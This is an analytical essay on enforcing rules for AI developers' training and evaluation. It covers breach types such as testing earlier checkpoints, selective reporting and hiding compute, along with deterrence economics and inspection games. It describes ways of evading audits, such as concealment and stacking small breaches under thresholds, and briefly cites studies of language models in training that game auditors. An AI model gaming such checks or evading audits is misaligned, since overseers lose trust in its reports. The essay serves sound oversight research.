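# Enforcing AI training and evaluation rules when breaches are hard to detect

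## What counts as a minor, deniable breach

Companies that develop advanced AI models face a growing number of rules on how they train those models and test them before release. These include laws and promises the companies have published about their own conduct. Some breaches are obvious, such as releasing a model without publishing any safety tests. Others do little harm individually, are easy to commit and to excuse, and take a lot of work to find. Sports federations and financial regulators have long dealt with breaches like these, but the problem is newer for AI developers.

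Suppose a rule requires a developer to test the final version of a model before releasing it. The developer runs its safety tests on a saved copy, trains the model for another three weeks, and releases the result. Its report gives the earlier copy's scores. Repeating the tests would have taken a week and delayed the launch. When a regulator asks, the developer says the later training only tidied up the model's formatting and made no material difference. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can compare the two versions, because the company never released the earlier one.

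OpenAI openly did something similar in December 2024, when it released its o1 model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the document reporting the model's safety tests, warns that the numbers for the model in actual use "may vary slightly". OpenAI listed a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions it had tested, described the later changes as incremental, and judged the earlier results still applicable. In the *o3-mini System Card*, it made a similar judgement about its adversarial testing and two tests of persuasion, and ran everything else on the final model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called testing such intermediate versions bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that they are nearly identical to the final models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained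 that the card was largely not testing o1, and that the scores were too low to take seriously even for a weaker earlier version. OpenAI disclosed all of this itself and was under only voluntary commitments at the time, but the argument, as in the invented case, was about whether the difference was material.

### Training runs, evaluations and safety frameworks

A model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a typical sequence of pre-training, "mid-training" to improve particular knowledge and skills, and post-training, in which the model learns from worked examples and rewards. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. They measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted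 in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A model can change after its release. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month. Without the month, a reader could not tell which version a score belongs to.

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure what it can do or tends to do. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because weak prompting can make a capable model look harmless. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, an AI developer, has warned that results can change when testers rearrange the answer options or switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This sensitivity makes honest testing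 harder and also gives dishonest testers an excuse for misleading results. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing also stays inside the companies.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting serious risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts cyberattack capabilities into three tiers and commits the company to evaluations before deployment. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the answer can be disputed.

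Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). New York's statute takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. In the European Union, binding duties to evaluate the most advanced models took effect in August 2025 (interface, 2025, *The GPAI Code of Practice*). Developers can meet them by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which its drafters call a voluntary tool in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. Industry accords add further promises, including the commitments companies signed at a summit in Seoul and the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A treaty between states to limit training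 is so far only a proposal.

### Four separate properties

The version swap in the invented case is minor, because by itself it does little harm or brings little gain. It is deniable, because the available evidence also fits an innocent explanation. It is easy to commit, because it takes little money, time or coordination, and here it even saves a week of work. It is also hard to detect, because an outsider would need much effort, or access that the developer controls, to find and prove it.

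These properties often occur together, but none of them implies the others. For example, a developer that publishes a required report three days late commits a minor breach at no cost and can blame a failed upload, but anyone can detect the breach by checking the publication date.

Suppose an engineer signs an absent colleague's name on the checklist for a routine test that did take place. The harm is slight, the forgery takes seconds, and no inspector would find it without interviewing staff. Once the colleague says she never signed, no innocent explanation remains. The forgery is hard to detect because the evidence is hard to get, but it is not deniable, because deniability depends on how little the evidence proves once an inspector has it.

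A breach can also be minor, deniable and hard to find but still take a lot of effort. A developer might exceed a compute limit by 3 per cent and hide the excess by splitting the work between two data centres under separate accounts. It could claim the halves were unrelated experiments, and inspectors would have to match records across sites to show otherwise. But the split would slow the run and tie up engineers for months.

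Whether a breach is minor may matter most for the public. If testers make a half-hearted effort on the one evaluation that decides whether a model needs safeguards against helping to build biological weapons, the breach is not minor, even though it is as easy to commit and deny, and as hard to find, as any other.

Breaches by AI developers are hard to detect mostly because outsiders lack access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* likewise starts from the problem that outsiders may struggle to know whether a company follows its own framework.

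### Errors, loopholes, disputes and large violations

A developer can break a rule by honest mistake or on purpose, and the two may look identical from outside. They differ in what the developer knew and chose. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected its newest model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records the correction, which came nineteen days after the card was published. Volunteering a correction is some evidence of good faith. A long run of mistakes that all make the developer look better is evidence against it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make the developer look better or worse, eight in a row would all make it look better about once in 256 times.

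Exploiting a loophole means following the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and it is lawful. Signatories of the European Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They may submit it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report without delay. A developer that always takes the full 15 days on these terms breaks no rule. The Code does limit such tactics, because signatories agree to read every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under a clause like that, conduct that follows only the letter of a rule can be a breach.

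In a dispute over an unclear rule, the parties agree on what happened but disagree about what the rule requires. The Code can lead to some such disputes because its definition of "model" covers many versions and leaves the relevant ones to be settled "as the context requires". In a current example, Forlini reports an allegation that OpenAI broke California's law by omitting the risk tiers in its own framework; OpenAI replied that it is confident of its compliance. A developer with a sincere reading of a rule has usually written it down before anyone asked and keeps to it when it is inconvenient, so a reading that first appears in a letter to the inspector deserves less trust.

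A secret training run at ten times an agreed limit is a major breach. It takes many staff, a great deal of hardware and active concealment, so it leaves more traces than a minor breach, and no one could explain it as a rounding difference. A single proven case would justify a long investigation, whereas hardly any minor breach seems to justify one on its own.

### Three hard cases

The developer that tested an earlier version would still have committed a deniable breach if its managers sincerely believed that the later training changed nothing but never measured it. The rule required a test of the final version so that no one would have to rely on such a belief, and the managers knew they were testing an earlier one. If a mislabelled file had sent the wrong checkpoint to the testers, it would have been an honest error.

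A breach is harder to classify when the developer discloses it. If a final-version rule had bound OpenAI when it released o1, the company would in effect have used the system card to admit a departure from the rule and argue that the departure was harmless. An inspector would not have needed to find out which version was tested. But checking whether the departure was harmless would have taken as much work as if OpenAI had disclosed nothing, because someone would still have had to run the tests on both checkpoints and compare the results.

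A developer may also test a model quickly without clearly breaking a rule. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given testers just days. The Decoder compares this with six months for the earlier GPT-4. OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automation. If a rule asks only for "adequate" testing, five days with good tools may satisfy it better than five weeks without them, so this would be a dispute over a vague standard. The short testing period would be a breach if internal messages showed that testers had called their own work incomplete and asked for more time without getting it.

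### Seven breaches open to AI developers

| Rule | Breach | What the developer does | Ready excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Wrong model version | Tests one checkpoint and releases another | The changes were immaterial |
| Evaluation | Reduced testing effort | Uses fewer attempts, weaker prompts or less time | Automation made testing more efficient |
| Evaluation | Selective reporting | Leaves out unwelcome results | Those runs were faulty or irrelevant |
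| Evaluation | Late publication | Releases the model first and the report afterwards | The review took longer than planned |
| Training run | Under-counted compute | Omits part of the work from the total | That part was a separate project |
| Training run | Banned method | Trains on data or in a way that the rule forbids | The data slipped in by accident |
| Training run | Skipped checkpoint test | Trains past a point at which a test was due | The next test covered it |

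The version of a model that gets evaluated varies, even within one company. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that all its evaluations used a near-final release checkpoint. Seven months later, xAI reported results for Grok 4.20 on the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated, although outside testers had tested an early snapshot. Testing the final version therefore seems feasible for at least a good part of the evaluations.

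Running fewer tests can make a result misleading even if every reported number is true. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success is about 92 per cent over fifty attempts (1 − 0.95^50), but about 40 per cent over ten. A developer that cuts the attempts from fifty to ten will therefore more often than not report, truthfully, that the model never succeeded.

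A developer can also exploit the same randomness through selective reporting. If repeated runs of a test scatter around the true score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer that runs it five times and reports only the lowest result understates the score by about 3.5 points on average. The European Commission's Code addresses this by requiring developers to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Late publication differs from the other breaches because the lateness is visible and only the reason for it is hard to establish.

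Under-counting training compute matters most near a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to fall under the strictest duties once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A main run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and a later fine-tuning round of 6 × 10^23 FLOP add up to 1.02 × 10^25, 2 per cent over the threshold. A developer that treats the fine-tuning as a separate project would report a figure 4 per cent under it.

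The Code also bars signatories from training their models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission, because training on a test makes the model's score on it unreliable. Test prompts can reach the developer's servers alongside customer traffic, so they can enter the training data through carelessness or by design. Signatories must run checkpoint tests, which are lighter evaluations at trigger points during development. They choose these points themselves, based on training compute or other measures, which makes it easier to argue afterwards that a missed test was never due.

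### How small breaches add up

A rule might require extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous skills. Suppose a developer's model would score 58 if the final version were tested properly. Testing an older checkpoint lowers the score by 3 points, putting less effort into the test lowers it by another 3, and reporting the lowest of five runs lowers it by 3.5. The published score is then 48.5, so the developer does not have to add the safeguards. Any one of these breaches alone would have left the score at 54.5 or higher, and the safeguards would still have been required.

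The same thing can happen over time. If a developer must reassess a model only when an update raises its score by more than 2 points over the previous version, ten updates of 1 point each can raise the score from 45 to 55 without a reassessment, and every step may be lawful. If the rule measured increases from the original 45, the third update would trigger a reassessment. The Code partly guards against this problem. It lets developers disregard "minor increases" in capability when they claim that a model is as safe as a reference model, but the reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, so developers cannot use each version in a string of unassessed ones as the baseline for the next.

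Competition spreads the habit from one company to another. The Decoder reports that sources told the Financial Times OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A developer that follows the rule and spends an extra week testing the final version loses time to rivals that test an older one, and may conclude that the rule has no force in practice.

An enforcement body that takes cases one by one will struggle to stop minor, deniable breaches. If an investigation costs $200,000 and a single breach does $50,000 of harm, dropping each case looks sensible. But a hundred such breaches do $5 million of harm, and investigating them all would cost $20 million. The body cannot afford to pursue every breach, so the few investigations it opens have to deter other breaches.

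## How detection and penalties combine to deter

A few investigations can deter many breaches only if developers that haven't been investigated still have a reason to comply. Economists explain that reason by the chance that an enforcement body finds and proves a breach, and by what the rule-breaker then loses. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) combined the two in the model that most later work builds on. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) traces the idea back to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham, and counts several hundred economic articles on it since Becker.

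### Becker's condition

Becker treats an offence as an ordinary choice. A person commits it if its expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources for something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

Let g be the gain from a breach, p the detection probability, and F everything the developer loses if an enforcement body proves the breach, including any gain it has to give back. With probability 1 − p the developer keeps g. With probability p it ends up with g − F. On average it gets:

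(1 − p) × g + p × (g − F) = g − pF

A developer that cares only about its average payoff complies when its gain from a breach, g, is less than the probability of detection, p, times the penalty, F. To deter that developer, the penalty must therefore exceed g divided by p.

Suppose that skipping a test brings a release forward by a week, which is worth $2 million, and that the chance of detection, p, is 5 per cent. The penalty, F, must then exceed $40 million to deter the breach. F would have to exceed $200 million if p were 1 per cent, and $4 million if p were 50 per cent. If the penalty only takes back the gain, F is $2 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 and the breach still pays $1.9 million on average.

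The detection probability, p, is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the breach. If a body inspects a quarter of all releases and its inspections find this kind of breach one time in five when it is present, p is 5 per cent. Inspecting every release would raise p only to 20 per cent, and F would still have to exceed $10 million.

Using these sums to predict a developer's behaviour means assuming that the developer knows p and F, weighs them, and cares about the average outcome but not the spread of outcomes. It also means assuming that whoever decides on the breach bears the loss, that the enforcement body can set F as high as it needs to, and that raising F leaves p unchanged.

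### Replacing inspectors with fines

Becker noticed that raising p means paying for more inspectors, investigators and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders respond only to the product pF, an enforcement body can halve p, double F, and get the same number of offences for less money. It can keep repeating this, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders sets p arbitrarily close to zero and raises F in proportion.

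Becker limited this result to offenders who are indifferent to risk or dislike it. A 50 per cent chance of losing $4 million and a 5 per cent chance of losing $40 million both cost $2 million on average, but the second deters someone who enjoys a gamble less. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment, and he inferred that these offenders liked risk. His argument therefore does not support a near-zero probability of conviction for them.

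If offenders dislike risk, a rare and enormous fine deters them well, but it puts a heavy burden on the few who pay it. Polinsky and Shavell count that burden as a social cost and find that the best fine is then generally below the maximum. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result by simulating firms that audit applicants who may be gaming a test. In the simulations, combinations with the same product of audit probability and penalty deterred equally, but social welfare was highest with a mix of auditing and punishment rather than with maximal punishment.

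### Where the premises fail

The law or the offender's wealth limits how large a fine can be. If the limit is $10 million, no fine can deter a breach worth $2 million to the offender unless the chance of being caught and fined is above 20 per cent. Polinsky and Shavell point out that Becker did not formally consider such a limit.

People also act on what they believe p to be. If managers think p is 1 per cent when it is really 5, they treat a $40 million loss as an expected loss of $400,000 and go ahead with the breach. If they think it is 10 per cent, half the penalty would deter them as much as the full penalty would at 5 per cent. In a paper on perceived risk, the research company NSI (2024) reports that people's estimates of their risk often, but not always, affect how often they break rules. An enforcement body can therefore weaken deterrence by inspecting so discreetly that nobody notices.

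Becker's inference also requires the chance of detection, p, to stay constant as the fine, F, rises. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, dropped that assumption and let offenders spend money to lower their chance of detection. He found that the highest possible fine is not always the best one, because higher fines make this wasteful spending more attractive.

Suppose the developer in the example can halve p to 2.5 per cent by spending $500,000 on concealment, perhaps by moving test records to a system that inspectors rarely ask about. When F is $10 million, concealment reduces the expected loss by only $250,000, which is less than it costs. When F is $42 million, the reduction is $1.05 million. The developer would otherwise have complied, because the expected loss of $2.1 million exceeds the $2 million gain. Concealment lowers the total expected cost of the breach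 to $1.55 million, making it profitable again. F would have to exceed $60 million to restore deterrence, and at that level a more expensive form of concealment may become worthwhile.

An AI developer may not need to hide anything to avoid detection, since it designs many of the records that an inspector would use. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how auditable its system is before anyone adopts it. The more auditable the system, the more likely usable evidence is to turn up. The model also includes a minimum level of auditability set by procurement or compliance rules. A minimum standard of record-keeping limits how far the developer can lower the chance of detection, which a larger fine cannot do.

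Two further reactions weaken the effect of large fines. Polinsky and Shavell note that severe sanctions may make juries less willing to convict, which lowers the chance of proof. Large fines can also lose effect when an inspector chooses where to look in response to what developers do. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this for firms that must delete people's data from AI systems, and finds that fines above a certain threshold add less and less compliance.

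### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have tested whether certainty (a higher p) or severity (a higher F) deters more. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, found that changes in police presence consistently deter crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later essay with the same main title, Nagin narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension, because almost all of the evidence concerns the chance of arrest rather than what happens between arrest and punishment.

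It is hard to measure how policing affects crime, mainly because crime also affects policing. A city with a lot of crime may hire more police, which would make police look useless in a simple comparison. The most convincing studies use changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the terrorism alert level in Washington rose four times. Police presence around the Mall went up by perhaps 50 per cent, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime places but not at others, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

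To test whether harsher punishment deters crime, researchers have compared people on either side of a legal line. In Florida, punishments jump at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but a study of individual records found no clear drop in offending at that age. In California, people with two "strikes" faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people with one strike, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. A programme of longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.

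This evidence counts against the policy of rare inspections and huge fines. The National Institute of Justice, a US research agency, concludes from Nagin's work that even draconian punishment deters poorly when offenders see only a slim chance of detection. Penalties still matter. Nagin describes an experiment on unpaid court fines in which the imminent threat of a short jail term made people pay, and he stresses that detection deters only if something unpleasant follows. His finding of diminishing returns concerns adding years to long sentences, not raising a trivial penalty to a noticeable one.

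The evidence applies only partly to AI developers. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly by being visibly present before an offence, and less by solving crimes afterwards. An inspector who reads a test report months later has no such presence. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less, and a misreported evaluation resembles fraud more than robbery. Part of the effect of arrest also comes from shame and lost standing, which may affect a company differently from a person. But a company with lawyers and accountants may be closer to Becker's calculating offender than a teenager stealing a car is.

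Research on companies is much weaker. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect only on individuals. Less rigorous studies tended to show larger effects, which is a reason to distrust the favourable results. There is also no systematic count of undiscovered corporate offences, so researchers may be unable to tell whether companies committed fewer offences or were caught less often.

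Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies and found somewhat different results. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. 3ie, an organisation that appraises evaluation research, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in this one. The case for inspections over fines is therefore plausible for companies, but less well established than for street crime.

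Most of these studies vary either certainty or severity, so they do not test Becker's claim that only the product of the two matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that held this product, the expected fine, constant, although its subjects were language models in training. Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers by about 4 percentage points. However, a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, whereas a company can take a fine into account after only reading about it.

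### Repeated breaches

A developer rarely commits a minor breach just once. If each breach has a 5 per cent chance of being detected and detections are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of twenty breaches is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

Repeated breaches are more likely to lead to at least one detection, but this doesn't strengthen deterrence if the enforcement body penalises only the breach it finds. Suppose each breach gains a developer $2 million and the body detects one in 20 on average. Twenty breaches then gain $40 million and lead to one penalty on average, so that penalty must exceed $40 million to deter them. The same penalty would be needed to deter a single breach.

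The penalty needed to deter breaches falls if proving one exposes the rest. Suppose an inspector who proves any of the twenty breaches can use the developer's files to prove the others. The developer then faces a 64 per cent chance of being penalised for all twenty, so a total loss of about $62 million is enough to outweigh the $40 million gain. That is a little over $3 million per breach, compared with $40 million per breach when each must be detected separately. This works only if the files still exist, the enforcement body has the legal power to read them, and old breaches can still be penalised.

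Independence is the other condition. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), an auditor checks whether a company trained a model as agreed by picking 10 of 200 training steps at random and recomputing them. The chance of picking at least one bad step is 5 per cent if there is one, 22.8 per cent if there are five and 40.9 per cent if there are ten. By Becker's condition, the loss would have to exceed 20, 4.4 or 2.4 times the total gain, respectively. The company has to seal its records before the auditor draws the sample, so it cannot place the bad steps where the auditor will not look. Because the selection is random, the chance of detection rises with the number of bad steps even if they all have the same cause, provided that checking a bad step reliably exposes it.

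When checking is unreliable, a common cause can greatly reduce the chance of detecting any of a group of breaches. Suppose one faulty script loads the wrong checkpoint in twenty evaluations. There is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors' method can detect this kind of fault at all, and if it can, they find each instance half the time. Each breach therefore has a 5 per cent chance of detection. If detections were independent, the inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the twenty. Here the chance is only about 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the method cannot detect any of them.

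Xia and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind when they used training statistics to flag suspicious steps. They flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the company had skipped the update. An auditor who relied mostly on the flagged steps would keep missing skipped updates, however many there were. Xia and colleagues therefore drew part of the sample from all the remaining steps.

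Although a common cause makes the first detection less likely, it also makes the remaining breaches easier to prove. Once inspectors find the faulty script, they can prove all twenty breaches by showing that each evaluation used it.

The chance of detection can also depend on the size of a breach, not only on the number of breaches. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) examines companies that train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, and treats the probability of detection as depending on how much output they take. If detection is reliable enough, a limited penalty can deter the practice completely.

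### Who gains and who pays

Becker's condition applies to whoever makes the decision, and inside a company that person may gain or lose a very different amount than the company does. Simpson and colleagues describe the head of the tax department at Tyco, a US conglomerate, who backdated transactions so the company could avoid reporting a $170 million capital gain. Only the company benefited directly, though they add that such offences may still reward employees indirectly, through promotion or bonuses.

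Some breaches mainly benefit the company, for example by bringing forward a release or producing a safer-looking score. If the enforcement body penalises only the employee who ran the tests, the company keeps its $2 million gain and can hire someone else to repeat the breach. The penalty needs to fall on the company and should at least remove the gain.

Other breaches mainly benefit a team or an employee. Suppose the head of an evaluation team receives a $50,000 bonus for meeting a deadline, and meets it by running fewer attempts than the rule requires. If p is 5 per cent and dismissal would cost her $300,000, her expected loss is only $15,000. A $40 million fine on her employer does not change that figure, but it gives the employer a reason to monitor her. A compliance office with access to the test logs might find the shortcut 30 per cent of the time, which would raise her expected loss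 to $90,000, more than the bonus. A penalty on the company deters breaches like this only if the company checks for them and disciplines the employees responsible.

Executives often gain from a breach through both their shares and their bonuses. One who owns 1 per cent of the company's shares gains $20,000 from a breach worth $2 million to the company. If the penalty F is $44 million and the probability p that an enforcement body proves the breach is 5 per cent, her share of the expected loss is $22,000, so she complies, as the company would want. A $100,000 bonus for launching on time raises her gain to $120,000, so she now expects to profit from the breach even though the company expects to lose. Making her repay the bonus if the breach is proved adds only $5,000 to her expected loss. The company would do better to stop tying the bonus to the launch date, since that lowers her gain whether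 or not anyone detects a breach.

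## Where and how often to inspect

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but an enforcement body chooses how often to inspect, and its choice depends on what developers do. When nearly everyone complies, inspections find little and the body is tempted to cut them. Once it does, developers can gain from breaches again. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

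### The inspection game

Suppose a developer must test the final version of a model before release but could skip the test. The enforcement body decides whether to inspect without knowing whether the developer has skipped it. Skipping the test gains the developer $2 million (g), and a proven breach costs it $20 million (F). An inspection costs the body $1 million (c). When there is a breach, an inspection finds it half the time (d = 0.5), and the body values each breach it catches at $10 million (B).

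If the body inspects every release, the developer complies, because its expected loss from a breach is $10 million, far more than its gain. But if the developer always complies, each inspection wastes $1 million, so the body stops inspecting. The developer then starts to breach, which makes an inspection worth $5 million on average to the body, so it begins inspecting again. Because no fixed pair of choices is stable, the game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

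The developer's payoffs determine the inspection rate. If the body inspects with probability a, a breach earns the developer g − a × d × F on average, while complying earns nothing. The two are equal when:

a = g/(dF) = 2/(0.5 × 20) = 0.2

The body's payoffs determine the breach rate in the same way. If developers breach at rate q, an inspection brings in q × d × B on average and costs c. The body is indifferent when:

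q = c/(dB) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2

Developers don't have to choose at random for this to work, since q can also be the share of developers that breach. Out of 100 releases, 20 then involve a breach. The body inspects 20 releases. On average, four of these involve a breach, and the body proves two. The other 18 breaches go unpunished.

### The paradox of penalties

The formula for the breach rate does not contain the penalty. If F doubles to $40 million, the inspection rate halves to 0.1 but the breach rate stays at 0.2. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion in his 1990 paper *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. In this model, the body can reduce breaches by making inspections cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding. If inspections found 80 per cent of breaches instead of half, both rates would fall to 0.125 at the original penalty.

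In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in a game between two language models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The auditor is also penalised whenever it audits a good answer. If each inspection of a compliant developer in the example above similarly cost the body an extra $1 million in complaints and disruption, the breach rate would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

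The paradox holds only for penalties that are already fairly large. With F at $3 million, breaching would cost a developer $1.5 million on average even if every release were inspected. That is less than g, so every developer would breach. Raising F to $5 million would cut the breach rate to 20 per cent, but increases beyond $4 million, where g equals dF, have no further effect.

The result also depends on the body inspecting less often when penalties rise. If a statute or a fixed budget keeps the inspection rate at 0.2, doubling the penalty F raises the expected loss to $4 million, twice the gain from a breach, and developers comply. The body may also value a catch more when the penalty is larger, perhaps because it keeps the fines or gets more credit for big cases. If that value, B, doubles when F does, the breach rate halves.

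It is also doubtful that real inspectors and developers settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is not generally stable when both sides adjust gradually, so behaviour may not converge on it. They therefore kept changing the rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tests by as much as 52 per cent, but a legislature cannot rewrite penalties that often. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, raises a different doubt because inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, and it turns to games in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance.

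### Announcing the inspection rate

If the body publicly commits to inspecting 21 per cent of releases, chosen at random, a breach loses the developer $100,000 on average (2 − 0.21 × 0.5 × 20 = −0.1, in $ millions), so the developer complies. The announced rate is barely higher than the equilibrium rate, but breaches fall from 20 per cent to zero.

The saving can be large. Suppose each breach does $12 million of harm, and catching it undoes $10 million of that. Without the commitment, 100 releases bring 20 breaches and $240 million of harm. Catching two of the breaches undoes $20 million of the harm, but the 20 inspections cost the same amount. With the commitment, the body spends $21 million on inspections and there is no harm.

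von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result and credits the idea to Michael Maschler's work from 1966. The inspector gains from committing as long as it prefers compliance to breaches at the announced rate. The inspected party earns the same as before, because in the mixed equilibrium it made no profit from breaching either.

The promise is hard to keep because, when every developer complies, each inspection costs $1 million and finds nothing, so a body short of money will want to skip some. If developers expect it to skip inspections, they go back to breaching. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel with a verifiable probability. A regulator could similarly draw releases in public and report how many inspections it completed, or a statute could set a minimum inspection rate. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*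 (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) examines which kinds of commitment matter when inspections are costly. In its model, an inspector that can commit fully leaves the most efficient agents uninspected and checks an intermediate group with some probability, rewarding those it finds truthful.

Announcing an inspection rate does not always improve compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* models firms that must delete people's data from AI systems. A firm chooses how thoroughly to remove the data's influence from its system, and more thorough removal makes the system less accurate. An auditor chooses how many tests to run. If ε measures how incomplete the removal is, m tests detect the problem with probability 1 − e^(−mε), so careless deletion is easier to find. A single failed test leads to a fixed fine and an order to remove the data properly. The model assumes that the tests are independent and that both sides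 know how much data people want deleted and how deletion affects accuracy.

If the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, the auditor's best number of tests is ln(20ε)/ε. For ε = 0.5, that is about 4.6 tests on average, with a 90 per cent chance of detection. For ε = 2, it falls to 1.8 tests, but the chance of detection rises to 97.5 per cent. When people request more deletions, firms delete less thoroughly to protect accuracy. The auditor may therefore do best by testing less when requests and fines are both high.

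In this model, announcing the number of tests always makes the auditor better off, because the auditor can take the firm's reaction into account. But the auditor values both compliance and fine revenue net of costs. If it gives revenue enough weight, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and firms delete less thoroughly. These results are theoretical, and the accompanying simulations use a small model that reads handwritten digits. *Governing AI Forgetting* also notes that China recently required fewer audits of personal data handling, as the theory would predict, but the change could have many other causes.

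### Why the dates should stay secret

An enforcement body can announce how often it inspects without revealing when. In a long-running air pollution programme, by contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particles in the air only once every six days and publishes each year's dates in advance. It chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of random dates.

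*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference probably comes from the monitoring schedule. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. The difference disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was none at sites monitored every day.

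The gap was much larger than average when more was at stake. It exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero after a period of clean air in the same county. Zou also found that 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures areas of 10 by 10 kilometres, which are too large to identify individual polluters.

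The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that predictable, intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch, soot at sites that measure every third day was 9 per cent higher when the monitors were off. Almost 36 per cent of intermittently monitored sites had worse air on average on unmonitored days. That share is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce the same pattern at many sites. The report found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

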